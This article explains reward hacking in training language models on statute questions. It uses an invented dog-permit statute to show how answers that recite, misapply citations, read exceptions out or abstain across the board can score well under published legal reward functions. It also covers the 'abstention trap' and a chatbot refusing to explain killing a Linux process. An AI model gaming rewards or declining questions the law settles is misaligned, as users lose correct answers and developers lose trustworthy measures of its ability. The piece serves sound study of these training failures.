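# Reward hacking in training language models for statutory fidelity

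## Applying a statute faithfully, and how a reward can be gamed

Reward hacking is a failure in which a machine learning system raises its training score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can fail in this way when developers train them to answer questions about statutes, the laws that a legislature enacts. The training score often measures something easy to check, such as whether an answer cites a real section of the law, but an answer can do that and still get the law wrong.

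"Statutory fidelity" here means answering from the statute's text, definitions and exceptions as they apply to the facts, and saying so where the statute does not settle the question. A fidelity reward is any training score meant to measure that quality. "Statutory fidelity" is not an established technical term. Edwards uses it in *Tuning Reward Models for Statutory Fidelity in LLM Agents*, but that is a marketing article by the chief marketing officer of a firm that sells AI to lawyers, and its charts are labelled "illustrative", so it shows only that the phrase is in use. Researchers have used similar terms. *LabourCrew* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for labour law in Bangladesh, uses "faithfulness", and *Closing the Loop* (2026), on training legal models with formally verified law, uses "structural fidelity to the statute".

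Faithful application matters for more than the quality of legal advice. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey proposals to design AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They argue that democratic legislatures make law through public and accountable processes, whereas private companies write most of the specifications that now guide AI systems. They add that law has long-tested methods for handling ambiguous rules and often requires decision-makers to give reasons. A system does not gain these advantages just by quoting statutes. The legitimacy belongs to the rule as the legislature passed it, including its exceptions, so a system that drops an exception is applying a different rule, which the legislature did not pass.

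### An invented statute and three tenants

Legal reasoning, as Kolt and colleagues describe it, starts by identifying the rules that govern a situation and then works out how to comply with them. With a statute, the reader finds the provision, reads its definitions and exceptions, and compares each element (each condition that the provision sets) with the facts. The reader then draws a conclusion or states what remains unsettled. The following section is invented, and no legislature has passed it:

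> (1) A tenant may not keep a dog without a permit.
> (2) "Keep" means to have charge of a dog for more than 24 hours.
> (3) Assistance dogs in training are exempt.
> (4) This section is not to be read as penalising the rescue of an animal.

Suppose a tenant without a permit minds a friend's dog for 10 hours. Subsection 1 is the relevant provision, and the question is whether the tenant "keeps" the dog. Under subsection 2, that requires having charge of it for more than 24 hours. A faithful answer would be: "You need no permit. You keep a dog only if you have charge of it for more than 24 hours, and you had this one for 10." The exceptions are irrelevant because the prohibition does not apply.

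A different tenant, also without a permit, takes in a stray and shelters it for 30 hours until the pound opens. Every element of subsection 1 is present, so the tenant would need a permit if the section ended at subsection 2, but subsection 4 rules out that reading. A faithful answer would be: "You needed no permit. Thirty hours counts as keeping, but subsection 4 rules out a reading that penalises rescuing an animal, and you sheltered a stray until the pound could take it." This answer involves a small judgement, because the section does not define "rescue". It relies on the word's ordinary meaning, which easily covers these facts.

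Now take a tenant who minds a dog for 13 hours on each of two days. The total is 26 hours, but neither stretch exceeds 24, and the text is unclear about whether the 24 hours must be continuous. A faithful answer would be, "You needed a permit if hours on separate days add up, but not if the hours must be continuous. The section does not settle which reading is correct." It might add that a court ruling on subsection 2 would decide the point, or even that the continuous reading seems more natural, if it presents this as an opinion. This is warranted abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer because the statute or the stated facts do not settle it. Abstention would also be warranted if the tenant with the friend's dog had not mentioned how long the visit lasted, and the right response would then be to ask.

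### Four ways to look faithful

A model can also give these tenants answers that look like careful legal work but are not. The table defines four such behaviours and gives an example of each using the dog statute.

| Behaviour | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket abstention | Declining hard questions whether or not the statute settles them | To the tenant with the stray: "This depends on the circumstances. Please consult a lawyer." |
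| Recitation | Quoting a provision correctly without applying it to the facts | To the tenant with the friend's dog: "A tenant may not keep a dog without a permit. 'Keep' means to have charge of a dog for more than 24 hours." |
| Misapplied citation | Referring to a real provision that does not support the proposition or does not govern the facts | To the tenant with the friend's dog: "You need no permit, because subsection 3 exempts the dog." |
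| Literalism | Applying a provision's isolated words against its definitions, exceptions or stated purpose | To the tenant with the stray: "You had charge of the dog for 30 hours, which is more than 24, so you needed a permit." |

To catch blanket abstention, a test has to include questions that the statute settles. The behaviour is hard to spot if a grader sees only questions like the one about the two-day visit, where declining is correct. Even there, "consult a lawyer" is a poor answer because it does not identify what the statute leaves open.

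A model that recites a statute accurately would get full marks from a program that compared the quotation with the statute book, but knowing a text and applying it are separate skills. *LegalOne* (2026), a paper on a family of legal language models, sets a separate task for each. In one, the model must reproduce a provision from the statute's name or the article number. In the other, it must match a description of facts to the right legal norm among 16 options, so a blind guess succeeds only one time in 16.

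The misapplied citation is hard for graders to catch because the answer's conclusion is right. The tenant with the friend's dog does not need a permit, and subsection 3 exists, so the answer would pass both a check of its outcome and a check that the cited subsection is real. The error would show up in other cases, because the same reasoning would excuse a tenant who had an ordinary pet for a year.

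Literalism is easy to confuse with textualism, the school of interpretation that gives priority to the enacted words. Kolt and colleagues list textualism and purposivism, which reads a rule in light of its aims, among the methods that designers could choose for an AI system. The choice makes no difference for the stray, because subsection 4 is enacted text and textualists and purposivists both have to apply it. A literalist answer about the stray is wrong under either method, so calling it wrong doesn't favor either one. The two methods might well give different answers about the two-day visit, because a purposivist would ask what the 24-hour limit is for.

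### How developers score answers in training

The training methods at issue come from general machine learning and not from law. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The thermostat can turn a heater on or off, and it earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random. Over many attempts it comes to choose the actions that earn points, and the room settles near the target although nobody ever programmed a rule about cold rooms. For a language model the question takes the place of the room temperature, the whole answer counts as a single action, and one number scores the whole answer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so that training seeks to maximise

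E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the question, y the answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the model before training. KL measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and β is a setting that controls how heavily the drift counts. The law enters this formula only through r. If r gives the same number to a recitation and to a faithful answer, training has no reason to prefer the faithful one.

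Someone or something has to supply r. A reward model is a model trained on comparisons of answers to predict which one evaluators prefer. People, or sometimes other language models, look at two answers to the same question and pick the better. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the standard design treats the difference between the scores as a prediction:

P(evaluators prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

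Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The reward model learns what evaluators chose, whatever their reasons. If tired evaluators tend to pick the answer with the longest quotation from the statute, answers with long quotations will score well.

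An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, with no special training required. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that gives the judge a question and two answers, asks it to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and tells it to ignore the answers' order and length. The judge then writes a short explanation and names a winner or a tie. Judges are much cheaper than human evaluators. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from AI systems has little noise but more bias. This difference matters for reward hacking because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of graded answers, while a consistent bias pushes the model in the same direction every time.

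A rubric breaks the grade into a list of separately scored criteria. One recipe that Lambert prints, for science questions, calls for 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and negative weights for common mistakes. For the tenant with the stray, a careless rubric might give one point each for quoting subsections 1, 2 and 4, and two points for concluding that the tenant needed no permit. An answer that quotes all three and reaches the right conclusion earns 5. An answer that only recites the whole section earns 3 out of 5 without saying whether the tenant needed a permit. Developers can also hand some criteria to a verifier, a program or model that scores all or part of an answer. A verifier can easily check whether subsection 4 exists, but checking whether it covers the stray is much harder.

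Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turns these scores into changes in the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics, and researchers have since used it for legal tasks. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Answers with a positive A become more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose that the model answers the stray question four times and the careless rubric scores a faithful answer at 5, a recitation at 3, a literalist answer at 2 and a blanket abstention at 0. The average is 2.5, and the values of A come to about +1.4, +0.3, −0.3 and −1.4. The recitation gains a little, although it did not answer the question, because it beat the average. Suppose instead that the question is too hard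 for the model and no faithful answer turns up, so that the group holds two recitations, the literalist answer and the abstention. The average drops to 2 and each recitation now gets about +0.8. A gaming answer does not have to outscore a faithful one. It only has to outscore whatever else the model happened to write, and on hard questions that may be a low bar. (Abstention does badly here only because the rubric gives it nothing. A score that deducts points for wrong answers can put it ahead.)

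A single score per answer also doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object that GRPO usually rewards final answers and ignores whether the legal reasoning is sound. They therefore use separate rewards for citing authentic statutes and for reaching a conclusion consistent with them. On the dog statute, the authenticity check would pass the misapplied citation to subsection 3, and only the consistency check might catch it.

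### Telling reward hacking from inability

All of these scores are proxy rewards, meaning that each stands in for the quality the developer wants and can diverge from it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving that quality, or while making it worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. It proves that, over the full range of ways a system could behave, including random ones, this condition holds only if one of the two scores is constant, and a constant score is useless for training. Almost any fidelity reward is therefore hackable in principle, but the theorem does not imply that a given training run will lead to hacking. How often that happens has to be determined by experiment.

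Outside law, experiments have shown the two scores diverging. Lambert describes one from 2022 in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, built a reward model from each half, and trained a chat assistant against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the assistant's score from that reward model stopped carrying over to its score from the other. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward gets better at earning the score on new questions too, and the problem is what the score measures.

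A bad answer alone does not show reward hacking. A model may tell the tenant with the stray to get a permit because training rewarded that style of answer, or because it was never able to handle an exception in a fourth subsection. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a way to separate these cases by defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, meaning some reference behaviour from before the optimisation. Its example is a traffic simulation in which the proxy reward is average speed. The self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic fast but leaves the cars on the ramps at a standstill. This counts as hacking because the true result is worse than typical human drivers achieve.

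The same idea gives a workable test for legal models. A bad answer counts as reward hacking only if training on the reward made it more frequent. Suppose that before training, a model gives the literalist answer to 40 of 100 questions like the one about the stray. If it still gives 40 afterwards, training has failed to teach it about exceptions, but this is not reward hacking. If the count rises to 70 while the proxy reward climbs, it is. If the count rises but the proxy reward does not, the training has some other fault. Abstentions have to be counted separately for settled and unsettled questions. A model that declines more often on unsettled questions like the two-day visit may have improved, so only a rise on settled questions, such as the friend's dog, counts against it.

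Sahoo and Shenk (2026) made this comparison in *Better Call Reward*, using a reward for legal style. Their model gave a properly formatted answer to 90% of yes-or-no legal questions before training and to 11% afterwards. The model could already produce the answer format before training, so a lack of that ability at the start cannot explain the drop. It is less clear whether the model could handle the legal questions, since its accuracy before training was 50%, no better than guessing. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show which feature of the training caused a change. A second run from the same starting model, with only the reward changed, would help narrow that down.

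Outsiders can rarely run the test on released models, since they seldom have the model from before the relevant training. Lambert describes a chatbot that, when a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), refused to help harm "any other living being". Lambert thinks blaming the reward for this literal reading of "kill" is unfair to the training method, because the developers' guidelines for the training data and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation) played a part.

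## The rewards used to train legal models

Several research teams have published the reward functions they used to train legal models, so anyone can calculate the reward that a gaming answer to the dog statute would receive. This calculation can show that an answer could score well without applying the law, but only comparing a model before and after training could show that it exploited this gap. The five reward functions below come from work on Thai and Chinese law.

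### Rewards for citing the right sections

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, used GRPO to train models that answer questions about Thai law. Each prompt holds a question and about ten sections of law. The model returns its reasoning, an answer and a list of citations, each in its own marked field, and the citations earn three scores:

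- Format: 1 if the output follows the required layout.
- Non-hallucination: 0.5 if the cited sections were among those in the prompt.
- Citation F1: between 0 and 1, for the overlap between the cited sections and the correct ones.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the cited sections that are correct, and R is the share of the correct sections that the answer cites. An answer that is badly formatted or cites a section from outside the prompt gets zero for everything, including its quality score. The preprint of the same study, *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025), describes a milder rule in which a failed check cancels only the citation scores that depend on it. Both rules discourage a model from inventing law, as does the statute-authenticity reward of Hu and colleagues.

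These scores depend on the citation list and the layout, not on what the answer says. If each subsection of the dog statute counts as a section, the correct list for the tenant with the stray is 1, 2 and 4. A model can list those three and then write, "This depends on the circumstances. Please consult a lawyer." Its citations score 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, the maximum. A recitation with the same list also scores 2.5, and so does the literalist answer if it lists subsection 4 and then ignores it.

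The misapplied citation scores lower. The correct list for the friend's dog is subsections 1 and 2, so an answer that cites only subsection 3 has an F1 of 0 and a total of 1.5. But a model that lists all three subsections loses very little, because its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.8 and a total of 2.3.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also tried two ways of scoring the answer itself against a reference answer. The first, which takes less compute, uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The score gets closer to 1 as the two lists get more similar. The second uses an LLM judge, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much of the reference the answer covers, and another point if the answer does not contradict the reference.

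The judge's scores narrow the gap but don't close it. Suppose the total reward is a sum with a maximum of 4.5. A recitation about the friend's dog doesn't contradict the reference, and a judge might well rate it as covering part of it, so it would earn 4. The blanket abstention covers none of the reference but doesn't contradict it, so with the right citation list it would earn 3.5. An honest attempt that cites the right subsections but reaches the wrong conclusion could earn as little as 2.5.

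### What changed in the Thai models

The researchers trained three models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen2.5 is a general multilingual model, and the other two, Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT1.5, are versions of it trained further on Thai text. The training questions came from 35 Thai financial laws. For comparison, the researchers also instruction-tuned each model, which means training it to imitate example answers.

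They tested everything on two benchmarks. NitiBench-CCL covers corporate and commercial law, resembles the training data and mostly has one correct section per question. NitiBench-Tax uses rulings of the Thai Revenue Department, and its answers are longer and usually depend on several sections. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded coverage and consistency. Consistency is 1 minus the contradiction score. All figures range from 0 to 1, and those for the small models are averages over three rounds of answers.

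| Model and training | CCL citation F1 | CCL coverage | CCL consistency | Tax citation F1 | Tax coverage | Tax consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before training | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| GRPO, judge reward | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GRPO, similarity reward | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
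| Typhoon2, before training | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| GRPO, judge reward | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GRPO, similarity reward | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5, before training | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
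| GRPO, judge reward | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| GRPO, similarity reward | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| GRPO, both answer rewards | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| GRPO, citation rewards only | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

On the familiar benchmark, GRPO with an answer reward raised citation F1 by 63% to 90% over the starting models, and the joint score, the average of the three measures, by 18% to 31%. In the results table, the 31% is a gain over the starting model. The gain over instruction tuning is about 14%, although the paper's abstract gives it as 31%. Two of the small models were slightly better than GPT-4o at citing sections, but GPT-4o's answers covered more of the reference and contradicted it less often.

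The tax results are much weaker. Qwen2.5 got worse at citing under both versions of the reward. The two Thai-adapted models improved their citation F1 by 13% to 66%, but from low starting points, and their coverage and consistency rose in some cases and fell in others. The search tool that supplied the sections missed so many correct ones that the highest possible F1 was 0.48. Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation between rounds. The paper calls GRPO's effect on this benchmark a stable uplift, which fits the joint scores of the Thai-adapted models but not those of Qwen2.5.

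A rise in citation F1 shows that a model has got better at picking section numbers out of those in its prompt, which is a real legal skill. F1 does not distinguish finding more of the right sections from listing fewer wrong ones, and it does not measure how the model used them. In one of the study's examples, a state agency signs a research funding agreement and asks whether it is exempt from stamp duty. Section 121 of the Revenue Code exempts government agencies unless they conduct commercial activities, and this agency's activities are commercial according to the reference answer. The model trained on similarity answered that the agency was exempt under section 121 because it was a state agency. It cited a correct section but left out the exception. An answer like this would get a perfect F1 if it cited only section 121 and the other correct provision, section 587 of the Civil Code.

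The judge-trained model got that question right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suspect that the similarity reward favours closeness to the final answer's wording over the steps needed to reach it, and their measurements give this some support. Answers with better coverage tended to be more similar to the reference on the commercial-law benchmark, but this relationship disappeared on the tax benchmark. Similarity was therefore a usable proxy on familiar questions but a poor one on hard questions. A training run with similarity took 104 hours of processor time, against 264 with the judge, so a developer with little money has a reason to choose it.

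The run that used only citation rewards comes closest to reward hacking. Citation F1 on the commercial-law benchmark rose from 0.43 to 0.67 while coverage and consistency fell by 1% and 2%, so the model got much better at what the reward measured without otherwise improving its answers. But citing the right law is part of answering well, the declines are small, and nobody counted whether recitations or abstentions became more common.

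### Rewards for the right final answer

Much of the Chinese work rewards the conclusion. *LegalOne* uses accuracy directly as the reward once the model moves on from memorising provisions to analysing cases. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, most of them from a public Chinese dataset, with the reward

R = 0.9 · R_accuracy + 0.1 · R_format + 0.1 · R_legal

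R_accuracy is 1 if the chosen option matches the standard answer and 0 otherwise. R_format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer each appear once in their marked fields. For R_legal, the legal validity score, an LLM judge gives the reasoning 2, 1 or 0 for consistency with the standard answer. The judge's instructions also mention the classic legal syllogism (rule, fact, conclusion) and proper citation form. The maximum total reward is 1.2.

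If the case of the friend's dog were a multiple-choice question with "no permit needed" as option B, an answer with the misapplied citation would choose B because "subsection 3 exempts the dog", and would earn 1.0 for accuracy and format. The standard answers in this training data contain no reasoning, so the judge can compare the argument only with B, and the argument does lead to B. If the judge gives it 2, the answer earns full marks. Even if the judge notices the mistake and gives 0, the answer keeps its 1.0, while an answer with excellent reasoning and the wrong option can get at most 0.3. Blanket abstention and recitation score badly because they choose no option. A warranted abstention would also be penalised unless the exam offered abstention as an option.

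Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on three Chinese benchmarks from 48.0% to 50.4%, and a procedure for revising answers after training raised it to 53.2%. A model trained with the legal validity score learned faster and reached higher accuracy than one trained without it. This is evidence that the score helps a model choose the right option, but it is little evidence about the model's reasoning. The paper lists the lack of any analysis of step-by-step legal reasoning among its limitations.

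Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, tried to reward the reasoning without a judge. Their formula is

R = R_format + R_legal · σ(ΔQ · T), with ΔQ = logits(answer | question, reasoning) − logits(answer | question)

R_legal scores the correctness of the final answer by criteria specific to each task. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities, and the formula averages them over the words of the answer. ΔQ, called information gain, therefore measures how much more confident the model is in its answer with its own reasoning than without it. The function σ, the same one as in the reward-model formula, turns ΔQ into a multiplier between 0 and 1, and T, set to 0.2, controls how sensitive the multiplier is to ΔQ. The multiplier is 0.5 when the reasoning leaves the model's confidence unchanged, 0.73 when ΔQ is 5, and 0.27 when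 ΔQ is −5.

Because the formula multiplies R_legal by the confidence term, a wrong answer with an R_legal of 0 gains nothing from confidence. But a right answer that misapplies a citation can score as well as a faithful one. For example, "Subsection 3 exempts the dog, so no permit is needed" leads straight to the correct conclusion, and it could raise the model's confidence as much as a sound argument from subsection 2, or more. No answer reaches the theoretical maximum, since σ is always below 1.

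The method raised average accuracy on five tasks like those in training from 61.4 to 71.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 72.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. On other legal tests, both gained about 2 points. When the researchers removed information gain from the larger model's reward, its average over the five tasks, computed slightly differently, dropped from 73.5 to 70.5. Most of the loss came from one task, predicting prison sentences.

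Dai and colleagues also gave the model's reasoning to a separate, larger model and found that the correct answers became easier for it to predict. This makes it less likely that the reasoning helps only the model that wrote it. But reasoning that merely stated the correct answer would also make that answer easier to predict.

### Rewards for layout, visible steps and style

Checking a model's answers requires labelled reference answers, which are expensive to produce. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report*, had millions of Chinese legal documents and considered it impractical to label them all. They describe two rule-based rewards but give no weights or formula. A format reward encourages the layout that each type of document requires, such as the fixed wording of a case summary. A process reward encourages intermediate steps before the final output. For example,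 the steps for calculating the sum involved in a series of robberies are to count the incidents, list the stolen items, find each item's value and add up the total.

As described, neither reward includes a check that the result is correct. All four gaming answers to the dog statute could earn full marks if they followed the prescribed layout and showed a few steps. The recitation would need the least change, since each subsection can pass for a step. The paper's tables on statutory questions and on extracting facts from judgments compare models before and after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), so they don't show what effect these two rewards had.

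The paper uses the term "reward hacking" for an error by a DeepSeek model that the team was considering as a starting point. A court document stated that the total stolen was 9,999. Instead of using this figure, the model reconstructed the robberies item by item and got the wrong total. Chen and colleagues suggest that an imperfect reward in DeepSeek's training biased the model toward complicated reasoning. This is a guess about another developer's training, with no earlier version of the model for comparison, and the error could equally be an ordinary mistake. The example is more useful as a warning about Chen and colleagues' own process reward, which encourages the same itemised procedure that led to the error.

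A reward for style can be even further removed from the law. In Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, style is one of three dimensions of quality, each with its own score:

R_style(y) = −(1/5) · Σ d_k(y) / s_k

The term d_k is the distance between the answer y and a collection of real Chinese judgments on feature k, and s_k puts the distances for the five features on a common scale. The features are the mix of legal terms, the mix of subjective words, the frequency of conjunctions, sentence length, and the share of short word sequences that also occur in the judgments. The best possible score is 0.

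This formula includes neither the question x nor the statute. A passage copied from a judgment about an unrelated dispute would score close to the maximum, and a literalist answer in the same style could too. The faithful answers to the three tenants would lose points for brevity, because sentences in the reference judgments average about 65 Chinese characters.

### Scores for content and reasoning

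The other two dimensions of *LexReward* concern substance. The Element score covers four things that a legal answer should contain:

R_element = (subjects + facts + statutes + decisions) / 4

An LLM judge scores each part from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer. The printed instructions instead tell the judge to give more weight to the parts central to the question. Under "statutes", an answer scores highest when it gives the law's name, the article number and the content of the rule. Under "decisions", a specific finding of liability scores high and a general conclusion scores moderately.

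The literalist answer about the stray fits this description well. It can name the tenant, state the 30 hours, quote subsections 1 and 2, and end with a definite finding that the tenant needed a permit. It earns full marks if the judge overlooks subsection 4. The recitation loses most of the points because it reaches no decision. A warranted abstention about the two-day visit might also lose some, because "the section does not settle which reading is correct" is not a specific finding.

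The Chain score averages four ratings of the reasoning, for order, completeness, correctness and non-redundancy. If a task prescribes reasoning steps, a program checks the answer against them. Otherwise, an LLM judge checks whether any steps are missing, come too early, lack support in the source or repeat one another. The literalist argument has its steps in order, repeats nothing and draws on the facts and the text for each step. Only the completeness check is likely to catch the omission of subsection 4, and it won't detect it if the prescribed steps don't include one for exceptions.

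Rubric scores like these often tie. If every answer in a GRPO group has the same score, every advantage A is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. To rank tied answers, the researchers trained reward models, called LexRM, on pairs of answers with different rubric scores. LexRM ranks the tied answers by whatever patterns it learned from those pairs, and no rubric specifies these patterns.

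In the first of the validation's two parts, the team used the scores to select answers. The genuine text scored higher than a model's imitation in 79% of pairs with the Style rubric and 82% with LexRM. For the other two dimensions, Element and Chain, the team used the scores to choose the best of five models' answers. The answers chosen with LexRM averaged 66.3 on Element, compared with 49.6 for the five models' average, and 50.5 on Chain, compared with 45.4. A general-purpose reward model with no special legal training did slightly better on Element (68.0) and almost as well on Chain (50.2).

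In the second part, the team trained Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The GRPO runs started from the fine-tuned models and used either LexRM or a simpler reward. The simpler reward was word overlap with a reference text for Style, and correctness of the final answer for Element and Chain.

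| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element (out of 100) | Chain (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| DPO | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
| GRPO, simpler reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| GRPO, LexRM | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The Element result is the most convincing, because that benchmark tests whether the model predicts the right charges, statutory articles and sentences, and whether it answers case questions and does calculations correctly. The Style result is much weaker evidence of quality, because half of that benchmark's score comes from comparing the text's features with those of real judgments, which is close to what the reward measures. On Chain, LexRM improved on fine-tuning by only 0.4 points.

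The Chain benchmark includes a score for how well an answer handles the statutes. The untrained model scored 42.1, the fine-tuned model 39.4, and the model with further GRPO training on final answers 37.9. During the GRPO training, the score for the judgment itself rose from 36.1 to 37.6. One would expect a reward for conclusions alone to produce better conclusions on a weaker statutory basis, but the differences here are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary by chance.

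*LexReward* describes separate models for each dimension and reports each model's score only on its own dimension, so it is unknown whether a gain in one carried over to the others. The model trained for style may have become better or worse at identifying statutes. The researchers also merged the three reward models into one, which nearly matched the specialist on Element but did clearly worse on Style (70% against 82%) and Chain (46.8 against 50.5). That comparison measures how well a reward model picks answers, not how training a model for style affects its legal reasoning.

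### What each component checks

The table lists the components of the five reward functions, none of which has a separate term for warranted abstention. *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning*, by Franzone, Noël and colleagues, does however include abstention in its reward-model data, which covers answerability (whether the available material is enough to answer the question), faithfulness, completeness and legal correctness. Other teams compute rewards from formalised law, using a program to work out the result the rules require.

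| Reward component | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The layout and the marked fields | Everything about the law |
| Non-hallucination | Whether the cited sections were in the prompt | Whether those sections govern the facts |
| Citation F1 | The match between the cited and the correct sections | What the answer says about them |
| Similarity to a reference answer | Overall closeness in content | Whether a decisive step or exception is missing |
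| Coverage and non-contradiction | How much of the reference the answer contains, and whether the two conflict | Whether an answer that contradicts nothing has applied the law at all |
| Final-answer accuracy | The match with the standard answer | How the model reached it |
| Legal validity | A judge's view of whether the reasoning fits the standard answer | A wrong provision that leads to the right answer, if the judge misses it |
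| Information gain | The rise in the model's confidence in its own answer | Whether the reasoning is legally sound |
| Process | The presence of intermediate steps | Whether the steps are correct or necessary |
| Style | Resemblance to the language of court judgments | The question, the statute and the conclusion |
| Element | A judge's view of the subjects, facts, statutes and decisions | An exception that the judge overlooks |
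| Chain | The order, completeness, support and repetition of the steps | An exception that the prescribed steps or the judge leave out |

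## When declining to answer earns the most reward

A model rewarded only for right answers has no reason to admit that it doesn't know. Under the accuracy score in *Unilaw-R1*, for example, a guess might earn a point and an abstention never does. A growing number of researchers therefore deduct points for wrong answers and give zero for "I don't know". This discourages guessing, but because declining never loses points, a model may earn more by declining every question than by answering them all, even if the statute settles every one.

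The experiments on this problem use general knowledge, school mathematics, logic puzzles and computer code, not statutes. The nearest legal case is Sahoo and Shenk's model, which mostly stopped giving properly formatted answers, but it was rewarded for legal style.

### The break-even point

Suppose a score gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the average score from answering is

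p · 1 − (1 − p) · λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and declining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns more on average than declining only if p > λ / (1 + λ). Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The model's chance of being right must be above 50% when λ = 1 and above 75% when λ = 3.

Suppose the model is asked ten questions that the dog statute settles. Five resemble the case of the friend's dog, and the model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. The other five resemble the case of the stray, and the model has a 40% chance on each.

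| Policy | Average score, λ = 3 | Average score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all ten | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Decline all ten | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy five | +0.1 | +0.3 |

With λ = 3, each easy question is worth 0.2 on average and each hard one −1.4. The best policy is to answer only the five easy questions, but the model has to recognise them. If it also answers one hard question, its expected total falls to 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, which is worse than declining all ten. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart has a 60% chance of being right on any question, so it does best by declining all ten. For this model, any penalty above 1.5 makes declining everything better than answering everything.

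If a wrong answer really does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, declining to answer all ten questions is better than answering them all. But tenants with a friend's dog then get no answer, when they would have received the right one four times out of five. If the developer chose λ = 3 only as a rough deterrent, the score overstates the value of declining, and a model can raise its score by becoming less useful.

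### How one abstention spreads

GRPO can lead a model to abstain on every question even though the model never computes these averages. Suppose λ is 1 and the model answers a question about the stray eight times, seven times wrongly and once with "I don't know". The mean reward is −0.875, so the abstention is 0.875 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.125 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an A of about +2.6 for the abstention and −0.4 for each wrong answer, so training makes abstention more likely even though the statute settles the question.

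A larger penalty doesn't change these values, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. One right answer in the group wouldn't reverse the effect either. At λ = 1, an abstention grouped with one right answer and six wrong ones is still 0.625 above the mean, and it falls below the mean only if right answers outnumber wrong ones.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, attribute what they call the "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. They sampled eight answers per question from two models on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Among the groups from which a model could learn anything about abstaining, this kind was the most common. When they trained a model with scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, its accuracy dropped early on. With batches of 64 questions, it soon declined every question.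 All eight answers to each question then scored 0, so further training had no effect.

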